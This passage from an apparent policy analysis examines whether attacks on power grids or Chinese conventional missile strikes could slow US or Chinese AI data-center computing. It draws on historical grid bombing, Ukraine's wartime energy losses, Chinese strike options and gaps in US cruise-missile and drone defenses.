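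American planners had hoped to paralyze the leadership in Baghdad. Griffith spent six weeks there as a prisoner of war, and most of the places his captors took him had no electricity. But the underground headquarters of military intelligence had lighting, heating, ventilation and a working kitchen, and another intelligence building had a generator and a running elevator.

### Serbia in 1999

NATO at first used weapons that short-circuited Serbia's power lines, causing blackouts without destroying any power plants. Engineers restored much of the supply within about a day. In late May, NATO switched to heavier strikes on the transmission system. Bennett and Coll (1999), in *NATO Warplanes Jolt Yugoslav Power Grid*, reported that three nights of these strikes left millions of people without electricity or water, including many in the three largest cities.

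At times, NATO cut power to as much as 80 percent of Serbia, although it destroyed only 35 percent of the country's electric power capacity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*. A blackout can spread much farther than the damage because undamaged plants shut down when the network around them fails. Operators can restart those plants once they can connect them to a working network.

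The war ended less than three weeks after the heavier strikes began, so nobody knows how long NATO could have kept the power off. Some advocates of air power credit the blackouts with helping to persuade Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević to give in. He had also lost Russia's support by then and faced a possible ground invasion.

### Ukraine from 2022 to 2026

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system for more than four years. In the first winter it aimed mostly at the high-voltage grid, according to Green Deal Ukraina, a research project on the country's energy. From March 2024 it launched large attacks on thermal and hydroelectric plants, which take longer and cost more to restore.

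The table shows how much electricity Ukraine could generate at various times. Most of the figures come from the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025), and the last is an expert's estimate in the Kyiv Independent (2026). They are not strictly comparable, but they all leave out most wind and solar power.

| Time | Available generating capacity |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | About 38 GW |
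| After the first year of war | About 19 GW |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 GW |
| Before winter 2024/25 | About 15 GW |
| Before winter 2025/26 (forecast) | 17.6 GW |
| Early 2026 | About 12 GW |

Ukraine's peak demand in a cold winter is about 18 GW. Part of its early loss of generating capacity came when Russian troops seized its largest nuclear plant. After that, capacity rose whenever engineers had a few quieter months and fell when Russia attacked heavily. Crews rebuilt the Trypilska power plant after Russia destroyed it in spring 2024, and in September 2025 a single attack by 19 drones severely damaged it again.

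The winter of 2025/26 was the worst so far. Russia damaged or destroyed about 9 GW of capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had before the winter, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Some outages lasted more than a day, but the system as a whole did not collapse (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, *Lessons from last winter*, 2026). Imports covered about a fifth of consumption, and repairs restored about 1.4 GW between December and January, according to Green Deal Ukraina (2026). By mid-March, households had some days without any restrictions, and Ukraine had begun exporting a little electricity again.

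Russia resumed mass attacks after the summer. On November 3, it launched 76 missiles and 289 drones. *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (Culverwell, 2026) called this the year's biggest attack on Ukraine's energy system. The attack hit sites in ten regions and stopped three power plants owned by DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company. In the first three days of December, Russia made more than 40 further strikes on energy sites, according to Ukrinform's *Лише за три дні зими РФ завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці* (2026).

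DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households in November, a record for the war, according to UA.NEWS's *DTEK Set a Record* (2026). Crews must have reconnected many of the same households several times, because nearly 4 million of the restorations were in the Odesa region, which had fewer than 2.5 million people before the war.

The latest forecast of Ukraine's power shortage, from the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group, runs to the end of March 2027. Without major new losses, the shortage would peak at 2.57 GW and occur in 8 percent of hours, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*. Heavier attacks would raise the peak to 5.67 GW and spread the shortage over 68 percent of hours. If a long cold spell accompanied those attacks, the peak would reach 6.67 GW. In the worst case, Ukraine would lack about 11 or 12 percent of the electricity its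 people need, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026). That figure is an average, and outages would be much longer in cities whose local networks are damaged.

Ukraine's energy minister said in August that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 percent of the country's generating capacity since 2022 (bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*). This figure and the forecast could both be right, because engineers have repaired many of the damaged plants and Ukraine needs less electricity than it did before the war.

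### How long repairs take

| What the attacker did | Time to restore service |
|---|---|
| Typical drone damage to a large energy site in Ukraine | Several hours to about half a day |
| First blackouts in Serbia, 1999 | About a day |
| Destruction of 11 of 13 North Korean generating facilities, 1952 | Two weeks until the nationwide blackout ended |
| Laser-guided bombing of Hanoi's power plant, 1972 | Six months |
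| Destruction of Baghdad's substations, 1991 | At least a year, by one engineer's forecast |

The longest delays come from replacing large transformers, the machines that change voltage. Nobody keeps many of them in stock, manufacturers build them mostly to order, and American utilities have recently waited two to four years for some. Engineers can often restore partial service sooner by moving a spare from elsewhere or rerouting power around the damaged equipment.

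An attacker has to strike repeatedly to keep power off for months. Between January 1 and February 24, 2026, Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the facilities of Ukraine's grid operator alone, according to OSW. Russia can do this because it borders Ukraine and its cheap drones are in range. The 76 missiles used on November 3 equal more than a third of a year's Tomahawk production, and the United States can spare few Tomahawks, as the previous section showed.

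Griffith thinks air planners have repeatedly and wrongly assumed that the enemy would not react. North Vietnam lost about 85 percent of its generating capacity in 1967, but it used about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations to keep power flowing to important users. North Korean factories staggered their shifts to use what power there was. The IEA reports that businesses in Ukraine have bought their own gas and diesel generators, and it takes Russia more resources to find and attack many small plants than a few big ones.

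### Whether data centers would be at the front of the line

A national power shortage would not stop AI data centers if the government supplied them first. According to the estimate cited earlier, thirty gigawatts of data centers would use about 2.5 percent of China's average load and 5 percent of America's. If an attacker somehow halved the supply, the data centers would need 5 percent of what was left in China and 10 percent in the United States.

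No attacker could knock out either country's power grid the way the United States knocked out Iraq's. China has about 400 times the generating capacity that Iraq had in 1990. At the rate of sorties per megawatt flown against Iraq, knocking out China's grid would take more than 80,000 sorties, and Gunzinger and Penney think the B-2 fleet could fly 40 a week. The comparison is crude because modern plants are larger and modern bombs more accurate, but even a hundredth as many sorties would occupy every B-2 for about five months.

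It is less clear that governments would put data centers first. Ukraine restores power to critical infrastructure before other users (UA.NEWS, *Today, the Russians carried out the largest-scale attack on the energy sector*, 2026) and limits industrial consumption (UA.NEWS, *Russia has attacked energy infrastructure, causing power outages in eight regions*, 2026). When a drought cut hydroelectric output in Sichuan in August 2022, the province ordered factories to stop so that homes could have the power. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users, including data centers, to be ready to disconnect in an emergency. Under peacetime rules like these, an AI campus could be among the first to lose power. But a government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence could quickly change the rules, leaving less power for everyone else on the grid.

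A campus can also lose power because its own connection to the grid fails, even when the rest of the country has electricity. To keep campuses offline this way, an attacker would have to damage the connection at every targeted campus and damage it again after each repair. This would take fewer hits per site than attacking the buildings, which matters to a country short of missiles. But the outage would be shorter, and the attacker would still have to find and reach several dozen sites deep inside the other country.

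### Backup generators and on-site plants

Most data centers have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or two, and these backups usually work. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers, drawing around 1,500 megawatts in total, to switch to backup power.

Diesel generators are poorly suited to running a giant campus for long. Supplying one gigawatt takes 330 to 500 large generators of two to three megawatts each, which together burn about 6 million liters of fuel a day. Delivering that fuel would take close to 200 tanker trucks a day, on roads that a war may have disrupted. Some developers also install less backup for training than for serving customers, since a pause in training does not disconnect anyone. Backup power would cover a blackout like Serbia's first ones, but not a winter of attacks on the grid like those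 in Ukraine.

Several American developers have installed gas turbines at or near their largest campuses because a grid connection would have taken too long. Such a campus can keep running through a regional blackout as long as gas arrives. To stop it, an attacker would have to hit the power plant, which is next to the data center and behind the same defenses, so it might as well hit the data center directly.

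### What an outage costs a training run

Since engineers save copies of the model during training, often many times a day, they lose only the work done since the last save when the power fails. They also need some time to restart and check thousands of machines. The delay is roughly:

time lost = length of the outage + restart time + work since the last save

Suppose engineers save a training run's progress every hour, the power is off for two days, and restarting takes six hours. The run then finishes a little over two days late. The chips are intact, apart from a few that fail in any sudden shutdown, and the pause does not make the model worse.

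Rolling blackouts would keep data centers idle for longer than the power is out, because they would have to restart after each one. A campus that loses power for four hours every day and needs another hour to restart loses 21 percent of its time. Over a year, that would be a serious nuisance, but if the country's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, two and a half months of growth would make up for the loss.

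Grid attacks could do the most harm by slowing the growth of AI computing capacity. New data centers need transformers and grid connections, and after a large attack they would compete for both with hospitals, water systems and whole cities. If grid damage kept a country from powering new chips, it would set that country back as much as a halt in construction would.

### The two countries' grids

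This effect would be stronger in the United States, where data center developers already have to wait for electricity. The country imports most of its large transformers. Its grid consists of three main networks with limited links between them. Texas, the state with the most sites on Epoch AI's map, largely has its own network. In February 2021, a winter storm brought that network within minutes of collapse and left more than 4 million homes and businesses without power, many of them for days. PJM, the regional system that includes Ohio and Virginia, failed to secure enough future capacity in its December 2025 auction to meet its own reliability target.

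China has roughly three times as much generating capacity as the United States, is adding more much faster, and is the world's largest maker of transformers. Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou produce more electricity than they use and send the surplus to the coast. Cutting the long lines that carry it east would black out coastal cities and could leave the inland data center hubs with more power than before. The coastal hubs, which get some of their electricity from elsewhere, and Chengdu-Chongqing, which relies heavily on hydropower, are more exposed. But China is already short of AI chips, so an electricity shortage would have to be severe before it limited China's AI computing more than the chip shortage does.

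Grid attacks would therefore delay American AI more than Chinese AI, but China has fewer ways than the United States to strike across the Pacific.

### Harm to civilians

If a government reserves scarce power for its data centers, other people get less. In Kyiv last winter, outages of several days left about 6,000 of the city's 11,000 apartment buildings without heat, affecting an estimated 2 million residents, and the temperature in many homes fell to 12°C. In Iraq, hospitals lost power, water purification broke down and sewage got into the water supply. Griffith cites an estimate of 70,000 deaths from the loss of electricity. Other estimates of Iraqi deaths after the war reach 100,000 or more, though they cover disease from all causes.

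The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives, and forbid even those if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over the attacks on Ukraine's grid in the first winter. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the harm to civilians was clearly excessive. Neither the United States nor China has joined the court, but both accept the rule.

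Military planners reply that radars, command posts and weapons factories rely on the same grid as everyone else. The Pentagon concluded that the loss of power in the first days of the Gulf War "helped reduce Iraq's ability to respond to coalition attacks." In the planners' view, a grid can be a lawful target, and weapons that cause short blackouts without destroying power plants reduce the harm. Griffith, who did not oppose bombing, reviewed attacks on electricity from the Second World War to Iraq and found that they usually failed to achieve their strategic purpose, partly because leaders and soldiers had their own power supply.

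The military case for attacking the grid is even weaker when the goal is to stop an AI project. Short blackouts are the easiest to defend legally, but they would do little to disrupt training, because data centers have backup generators and can resume from saved progress. A seriously disruptive outage would have to outlast supplies of fuel and spare parts, as well as the government's ability to keep data centers running through rationing. By then, millions of people would have lost water and heat.

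## China's conventional options against the continental United States

China's conventional missiles are mostly for targets in Asia and the western Pacific. The Department of War estimates that Chinese strikes would probably be effective within 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 kilometers) of the Chinese mainland. That range covers the western Aleutian Islands but almost nothing else in the fifty states. Seattle is about 7,000 kilometers from the nearest part of China, and Ohio is more than 9,000. To attack American data centers, China would have to bring weapons across an ocean or use intercontinental-range missiles.

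### Early strikes and repeat strikes

*No Sanctuary* (2023), by William Kim and Elbridge Colby, sorts China's options by whether China could use them more than once. Kim and Colby wrote the study for the Marathon Initiative, a Washington think tank, and a Pentagon agency sponsored it. Colby became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025.

Early-strike weapons have to be near the American coast when the war begins. China could hide them, or it could keep them on ships in international waters, where any ship has the right to sail. Most are cruise missiles, which are cheap enough to fire in large numbers. But China could make only one such attack, because American forces would then sink the ships that launched the missiles and keep others away.

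Repeat-strike weapons can hit the United States when launched from China or from aircraft that return to China, so China could use them throughout a war. They cost far more, so China would have fewer of them.

Kim and Colby expect China to open with a large early strike and then use its expensive weapons on whatever survived. This approach would suit an attack on a limited number of military targets. Holding back American AI for years would take repeated large strikes, which neither kind of weapon allows.

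The study counts Alaska and Hawaii as part of the U.S. homeland. Some of its strongest evidence concerns those two states, which have few if any large AI data centers.

### What China has fielded, tested and displayed

| Option | Public status | Reach | Volume | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in shipping containers | Displayed; no confirmed deployment | Many inland sites, but only from the Atlantic or the Gulf of Mexico | Possibly hundreds, once | Little or none |
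| Surface warships | Fielded; have sailed near Alaska | Same | Up to 112 missiles per ship, once | Weeks |
| Cruise missile submarines | New class entering service | Same | Probably dozens, once | Little, if undetected |
| Atlantic or Caribbean bases | Suspected | Mainly support for ships | None directly | Months or years |
| H-6N bomber with a ballistic missile | Fielded | Alaska; continental states only with refueling | One missile per aircraft | Hours |
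| H-20 stealth bomber | In development | Alaska; continental states only with refueling | Few sorties | Possibly little |
| DF-27 missile | Fielded, reportedly in limited numbers | Alaska, Hawaii and the northwestern states | Low | About half an hour or less |
| Longer-range missile with a conventional warhead | Discussed in Chinese military writings | All states | Low | About half an hour or less |
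| Glider launched into orbit | Tested in 2021 | All states | Low | Uncertain |

The Pentagon's December 2025 report covers events only through the start of that year, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. It also concentrates on new information and leaves out many older assessments (Korda, 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). A weapon's absence from the report is therefore only weak evidence that China has given it up.

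### Weapons that China would have to bring close

Several countries have developed missile launchers that fit inside standard shipping containers. Chinese companies displayed such launchers at air shows in 2016 and 2022, and a 2019 news report claimed that China was developing one for a land-attack version of its YJ-18 antiship missile. In December 2025, photographs from Shanghai appeared to show a cargo ship carrying dozens of containerized launch tubes. The installation might have been a trial or a display, and the photographs don't establish that China has armed any merchant ships for war.

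The missiles at the air shows were small or built to hit ships. The antiship version of the YJ-18 flies roughly 540 kilometers, so a ship 500 kilometers from the American coast could hit targets only about 40 kilometers inland. China's main land-attack cruise missile flies about 1,500 kilometers. From the same distance offshore, it could reach 1,000 kilometers inland, which covers Virginia, Ohio and Texas but not Nebraska or Iowa. The ship would have to be in the Atlantic or the Gulf of Mexico, because hardly any of the sites in those states are within 1,000 kilometers of the Pacific.

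China has about 8,000 merchant ships, and a large container ship could carry far more missiles than China would probably risk on it. The need for secrecy limits the size of an attack from these ships more than space does, because each additional ship, crew and loading port gives American intelligence another chance to discover the plan. After one attack, the United States would treat every Chinese merchant ship near its coasts as a threat.

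Ha (2026) judges in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* that China is probably getting better at mobilizing civilian resources for military use. This might make merchant ships easier to requisition, but an invasion of Taiwan would also require many civilian ships, so the improvement is weak evidence that China plans to attack the United States.

**Warships.** China's most powerful surface warship, the Type 055, has 112 vertical launch cells, each of which can hold a cruise missile. The Type 052D destroyer has 64. The 1,200 missiles in the earlier example would nearly fill 11 Type 055s, leaving little room for the missiles the ships need to defend themselves. China had completed eight Type 055s by 2023.

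The United States would also have plenty of warning if warships approached. The voyage from Shanghai to California takes about two weeks at an ordinary cruising speed, and reaching the Atlantic takes longer. The encounters that Kim and Colby cite were all near Alaska. In one of them, in 2022, a U.S. Coast Guard ship met three Chinese and four Russian warships north of the Aleutians. In a crisis, American submarines and aircraft would closely follow any group of Chinese warships like these.

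**Submarines.** A submarine could approach with less warning. China's Type 093B is a nuclear-powered submarine that probably carries land-attack cruise missiles. The Pentagon expected it to enter service by the mid-2020s, and China has since launched several submarines that outside analysts identify as this type. None is publicly known to have patrolled off the continental United States.

China's nuclear submarines are noisy, so once a war started they would have trouble getting past the island chain off China's coast and returning to reload. Kim and Colby therefore classify them as early-strike weapons for now. Each submarine would also almost certainly carry far fewer missiles than the 154 on an American guided missile submarine.

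**Overseas bases.** China has sought a naval base in Equatorial Guinea, according to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, and has considered sites in Angola and Namibia. The Department of War believes that China wants military access to Africa's Atlantic coast. A base in Equatorial Guinea could supply ships and submarines, but it would be about 9,500 kilometers from Virginia, too far for cruise missiles launched from there.

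Chinese companies own ports and docks near the United States, including some in Mexico, Cuba and the Bahamas. Kim and Colby worry that China could place containerized missiles in such ports without telling the host government. They cite no evidence that it has done so. The Department of War describes China's arms sales and military training in Latin America as modest and says China is making greater inroads there through space projects and soft power.

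### Weapons that China could use repeatedly

**Bombers.** China's H-6N bomber can refuel in the air and carry one large ballistic missile under its body. Kim and Colby put the missile's range at 3,000 kilometers, and the H-6's combat radius is roughly 3,500 kilometers. Without refueling, an H-6N from China's northeastern border could threaten Alaska, but its missile would fall about 500 kilometers short of Seattle.

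To hit Ohio, the aircraft would have to fly more than 6,000 kilometers from China before launching, which would take several refuelings. Even if every missile reached its target, the 600 hits in the earlier example would take 600 sorties.

Russia could make it easier for Chinese bombers to reach the United States by letting them and their tankers use its airspace. In July 2024, Chinese and Russian bombers flew together into the zone around Alaska where the United States requires aircraft to identify themselves. The zone extends well beyond American airspace. But Russia would be joining the war if it helped China bomb the United States, and the two countries have no mutual defense treaty. The Department of War describes mutual distrust between them.

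China is also developing the H-20, a stealth bomber that probably resembles the American B-2. In 2023, Kim and Colby thought it could enter service in the mid-to-late 2020s. The Pentagon's list of China's main aviation developments in 2024 includes the first flights of three other aircraft but no flight of an H-20. With a range of 11,000 kilometers, an H-20 could strike Alaska and return without refueling. Nebraska, the nearest of the five states with the most mapped AI data centers, is at least 8,500 kilometers from China, so an H-20 would need tankers to bomb it and return.

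The DF-27 is the longest-range conventional missile that China is known to have in service. According to leaked American intelligence documents, China tested it successfully in February 2023 and had fielded it in "limited numbers." The Pentagon's 2025 report lists it as a conventional intercontinental missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, for use against ships and land targets. *Key Pentagon China Military Power Report Reveal* (Erickson, 2025) notes that 8,000 kilometers is enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and part of the continental United States.

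With an estimated range of 8,000 kilometers, a DF-27 launched from China's northeastern corner could reach only a small part of the continental United States, in the Pacific Northwest and northern California. Those regions have data centers, but the five largest American AI campuses are all more than 9,000 kilometers from China. The range estimate comes from a single chart in the Pentagon's report, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The previous year's report discussed the missile at more length and considered a nuclear role for it. If the DF-27 flies 1,000 kilometers farther than the chart indicates, Nebraska and Iowa are within range.

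**Longer-range missiles.** China's nuclear missiles can already reach the continental United States. In September 2024, China fired an unarmed DF-31B about 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific. Launched from northern China, a missile with that range could reach every large American AI campus. A 2004 Chinese military text suggested arming intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads to resist American intervention, but no conventionally armed version of China's longest-range missiles is publicly known.

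Hitting a particular building from that far away is difficult but possible. In 2002, an American submarine-launched missile with an experimental warhead landed within several meters of the point its navigation system was steering it toward. Congress later canceled a plan to put conventional warheads on such missiles, partly because another country could mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

A shortage of missiles is a bigger obstacle. If each missile had a 0.8 probability of arriving, China would need 750 missiles for the 600 hits in the earlier example. The Pentagon estimated in its 2024 report that China had about 400 intercontinental missiles of all types, and most of those carry nuclear warheads.

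**Orbital gliders.** In 2021, China tested a glider that traveled about 40,000 kilometers around the world, partly in orbit. American officials said it missed its target but "came close." Such a weapon could reach any part of the United States from any direction. Kim and Colby conclude that it may not be accurate enough for a single conventional warhead, though it could scatter smaller ones or carry a nuclear weapon.

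They also considered armed high-altitude balloons and missile launchers on the seabed, but found no evidence that China is developing either. Balloons would be cheap but would take days to arrive and could easily miss their targets.

### A serious threat, but not a campaign

Kim and Colby argue that analysts have neglected the danger of a conventional attack on the American homeland. Studies of China's conventional forces have mostly covered the western Pacific, and studies of threats to the homeland have mostly covered cyberattack and nuclear war. A conventional attack on the homeland would fit the writings of Chinese strategists, who favor paralyzing an enemy by hitting a few vital parts of its military system over destroying its forces one by one. The writings Kim and Colby reviewed do not explicitly call for attacks on the United States, but many of the vital parts of the American military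 system are there.

More recent evidence supports some of this. The Department of War finds that newer Chinese texts endorse precision strikes far outside the immediate combat zone and show growing comfort with escalation. Its report also says that China's buildup has made the U.S. homeland "increasingly vulnerable." This support is not entirely independent of the study, since Colby was running the Pentagon's policy office when the report came out.

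*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, the 2026 post that presents the strike-and-delay model, nevertheless calls a preemptive Chinese strike on American compute "almost infeasible." The model does not simulate Chinese weapons, so this is the modeler's judgment rather than a result.

The post adds that an American counterstrike could leave China further behind than it was before attacking. The modeler thinks a Chinese attack would be much more plausible if destroying a few data centers could gain China several years.

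Kim and Colby wrote about a few damaging hits, while the modeler wrote about a multiyear delay. To see the difference, suppose China disables the five largest American campuses in one surprise attack. If each campus takes 20 hits to disable and half the missiles arrive, China needs 200 cruise missiles, a plausible number for an early strike. The campuses total 4.4 gigawatts, so at Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, the owners could lose up to $128 billion in buildings and equipment, more than any foreign attack on the United States has destroyed.

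Destroying the five campuses would hardly slow American AI, however. They have about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Assuming for illustration that the United States has three-quarters of the world total, they have a sixth of American compute. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, new data centers would replace the loss in under two months. A year after the attack, the United States would be about two weeks behind schedule.

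The delay could be longer if the leading developer were training its most important model at one of the five, though the developer could resume training at another campus from a saved copy. The attack might also unite the American public behind the war, which Kim and Colby call a "Pearl Harbor effect." That would make it easier for Washington to pay for new data centers and give the leading project more of the surviving chips.

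China would need to keep attacking to prevent this recovery, but it would already have used up its early-strike weapons. If it had 100 conventional missiles that could reach the Midwest, far more than any public evidence suggests, and 80% of them got through, they could disable four large campuses at 20 hits each, or 16 at five hits each. To continue the attacks, China would then have to build more missiles while American companies built more data centers.

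Kim and Colby similarly think that seriously degrading the American power grid or water systems would take a large campaign, probably beyond China's abilities until about 2033. China would have far fewer targets in several dozen AI campuses than in a national grid, but it would still have to hit many distant sites repeatedly as their owners restored them.

The data centers they discuss are those that serve the American military. Official estimates put the number at around 3,000, but it may be more than twice that. They think attacking all of them would be impractical, but that China could do significant harm by hitting a few that are critical to operations. The leading AI developers do not have a similarly small set of buildings whose loss would stop their work for long.

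### Why the asymmetry favors the United States

China and the United States face the same distance across the Pacific, but the United States has spent decades preparing to fight across it. It has territory, allies and bases near China, while China has nothing similar near the United States. Seattle is more than ten times as far from China as the US bases on Okinawa are.

China has no stealth bomber in service to match the B-2, and its submarines are noisier than American ones. Its medium- and intermediate-range missiles could devastate American bases in Asia but cannot reach the continental United States.

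China would also have more sites to destroy, and American developers could replace lost chips faster than Chinese ones could.

American air defenses are much thinner than China's, so a Chinese cruise missile launched from within range might be more likely to reach its target than a Tomahawk fired at Shanghai. This would help China most in a surprise attack, but China would still need a way to bring more missiles within range for a second attack.

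China's limited ability to strike the continental United States with conventional weapons weakens MAIM. If American developers keep their lead, Beijing will have more reason than Washington to sabotage its rival's AI project, but less ability to do it with conventional strikes. An American government trying to build superintelligence might fear Chinese hackers, spies or small drones launched inside the country, but would have little reason to fear a long bombing campaign.

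### What would narrow the gap

Quieter submarines would probably help China most. China is developing the Type 095, which should be quieter and may have vertical launch cells for cruise missiles. If such submarines could cross the Pacific, fire and return to reload during a war, China could make large strikes repeatedly. It would need dozens of them and crews experienced in long patrols. China's submarine program has had at least one failure. According to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025), the Pentagon confirmed that the first submarine of another new class, the Type 041, sank at its pier while preparing for sea trials.

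China would avoid the problem of crossing the ocean if it mass-produced a cheaper missile with a range of 10,000 kilometers. It has more industrial capacity for such an effort than the United States. A defense consultancy found that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. But each intercontinental missile would use money that could buy several shorter-range missiles for a war over Taiwan.

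The H-20 would give China its first aircraft able to drop cheap bombs on the American interior, but only if China also had enough tankers and safe airspace for them. The nine aircraft carriers China plans to have by 2035 would help less, because their fighters have short ranges, so the ships would have to survive near the American coast.

China can already find U.S. AI data centers. It had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance or reconnaissance at the end of 2024, according to the Department of War, and those satellites could also photograph the damage from a strike. It is less clear how reliably China's missiles would work. Xi Jinping has fired two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and one of its top engineers during an anticorruption campaign.

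American developers could also narrow the gap by concentrating their data centers. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns that if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, defense planners will have to consider how to protect them. If developers put most of the country's AI compute in only five or ten places, China could do far more harm with the few weapons that can reach them.

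## How well the United States is defended against cruise missiles and drones

China's best chance of hitting American data centers with conventional weapons is a surprise attack with cruise missiles launched from ships or submarines. The number of missiles that reach their targets would depend on defenses that the United States built mainly for other threats.

### Built for bombers and a few ballistic missiles

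NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that guards the continent's airspace. Its first task was to shoot down Soviet bombers before they could drop nuclear weapons. After September 11, 2001, it turned to hijacked airliners and stray private planes. In March, its commander, who also heads U.S. Northern Command, told the Senate that in 2025 NORAD launched alert fighters 77 times and diverted fighters already on patrol 136 times (Guillot, 2026, *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*). These fighters were sent to identify unauthorized aircraft and escort them away from Washington and other restricted areas. NORAD also intercepted long-range Russian aircraft near the United States and Canada 16 times.

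Missile defense developed separately. A 1999 law committed the country to protecting itself only from a "limited ballistic missile attack", according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Congress later dropped the word "limited" but kept the focus on ballistic missiles. The plan was to stop missiles launched by small hostile states or by accident, and to deter China and Russia with nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

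The interceptors that defend the United States against long-range ballistic missiles are based in Alaska and California. They destroy warheads by colliding with them in space, but cruise missiles stay in the atmosphere. *National Cruise Missile Defense*, a 2021 Congressional Budget Office study, calls existing ballistic missile defenses "ill-suited" to stopping missiles that fly close to the ground.

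In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defense of citizens and "critical infrastructure" against any foreign attack from the air. The program that followed, Golden Dome, is still at an early stage.

### Detecting a low-flying missile

The earth's curvature hides a low-flying missile from American radars just as it does from Chinese ones. CSIS (2021) calculated how far away a radar could detect a target flying at 300 feet (91 meters). The last two columns of the table follow from those distances, assuming that the missile flies at 900 kilometers an hour and that the radars' coverage doesn't overlap.

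| Height of the radar | Detection range | Warning time | Radars needed to cover the lower 48 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 meters, on the ground | 46 km | 3 minutes | About 1,200 |
| 3,000 meters, on a tethered balloon | 267 km | 18 minutes | About 36 |
| 18,000 meters, on an aircraft | 598 km | 40 minutes | 7 or 8 |

A few radars in the air could therefore replace hundreds on the ground, but keeping them there is hard. The Army tried a pair of tethered balloons in Maryland. In October 2015 one broke loose and drifted into Pennsylvania, dragging a cable that cut power to thousands of homes, and the program did not recover. Aircraft work better, but keeping one in position day and night takes several, and the Air Force has fewer than 20 early-warning aircraft to cover the whole world.

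Over-the-horizon radar is the main plan for earlier warning. In April 2025, Guillot told Congress that the future network would include satellites that track aircraft and cruise missiles, over-the-horizon radars on land, and fighters, according to Northern Command's journal, The Watch (2025). Nearly a year later, he still listed the satellites and radars among systems that "will be integrated" into the defense.

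Like China's, these radars would give early warning but not a track precise enough for a fighter or a missile battery to fire on. They also have a blind zone that can extend for hundreds of kilometers, so they have to be built well inland to watch the waters just off the coast.

### Identifying and intercepting it

More than 5,000 aircraft are in American skies at busy times, so defenders must confirm that a radar track is a missile before they shoot. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) considers this a serious weakness. Cruise missiles leave so little time that any delay in identifying them could let them through, even with advanced computers helping commanders decide. An attacker could also fire more missiles at one place than its defenses could handle.

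Fighters can intercept cruise missiles if someone tells the pilots where to look. But The War Zone's *Cruise missile shield could see SAM sites return to critical locales* describes the standing air defense of the United States as "a relative handful of fighters" on alert near important places. The only permanent ground-based air defenses it reports in the lower 48 states are NASAMS and Avenger, medium- and short-range missile systems that back up the fighters around Washington.

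Most of the United States today matches the earlier case of a surprised or ineffective defense, in which up to 90 percent of cruise missiles reach their targets. If 90 percent did, China would need about 110 missiles to disable the five largest AI campuses, compared with 200 in the previous section's example.

Guillot says that Russia currently has the greatest ability to threaten North America, but that Chinese leaders will be able to strike it with conventional cruise missiles from submarines and aircraft "in the coming years".

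### Drones over bases, and who may bring them down

Small drones are also hard to detect, because they are about the size of a large bird, fly low and slowly, and can take off a few kilometers from the target. In December 2023, drones appeared over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights, and the military did not bring any down. Guillot told the Senate in February 2025 that roughly 100 installations had reported about 350 drone detections over the previous year. Many of these drones could have belonged to hobbyists, since it is difficult to establish who owns a drone.

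Northern Command can rush a "flyaway kit" of equipment and operators to a base that cannot cope with drones on its own. It had bought one kit by March 2026 and expected more that spring. A team tried the kit out at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in October 2025. Four months later, in the first hours of the war with Iran, a kit detected and defeated small drones over what Guillot calls a "strategic U.S. installation". Troops on the southern border have stopped more than 100 drones that were following their patrols.

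A few mobile kits are little for a country with hundreds of bases, and none of them is for private companies.

The law is also an obstacle. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one is a crime unless Congress has made an exception. The military has an exception for certain bases, depending on what they do. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Inspector General warned that the services had no consistent policy on which bases qualify, and that some bases where drones had intruded did not qualify. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Energy have their own exceptions. In December 2025 Congress also authorized trained state and local police to act against threatening drones over critical infrastructure.

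Private companies still have no authority to jam drones or shoot them down. A data center's guards can report a drone hovering overhead, but they could face prosecution if they disabled it. This matters most in peacetime, when guards may not know whether the drone belongs to a spy or a hobbyist. In an open war, the president could order the military to protect the site, though troops and equipment would have to get there first.

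### The price of covering the whole country

The CBO estimated in 2021 that the cheapest nationwide cruise missile defenses it studied would cost $75 billion to $180 billion to buy and operate for 20 years. These combine radars on aircraft or satellites with fighters and surface-to-air missiles. The most expensive would cost about $465 billion. Breaking Defense's *Costs of cruise missile defense may top benefits, suggests CBO* (2021) splits these totals into $13 billion to $97 billion for the initial purchase, $700 million to $18 billion a year for operations, and the cost of replacements.

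Breaking Defense also describes the low end of the range, $75 billion, as the cost of protecting selected high-value facilities. The CBO's own summary gives that figure as the cost of defending all the lower 48 states, so defending only selected facilities should cost less.

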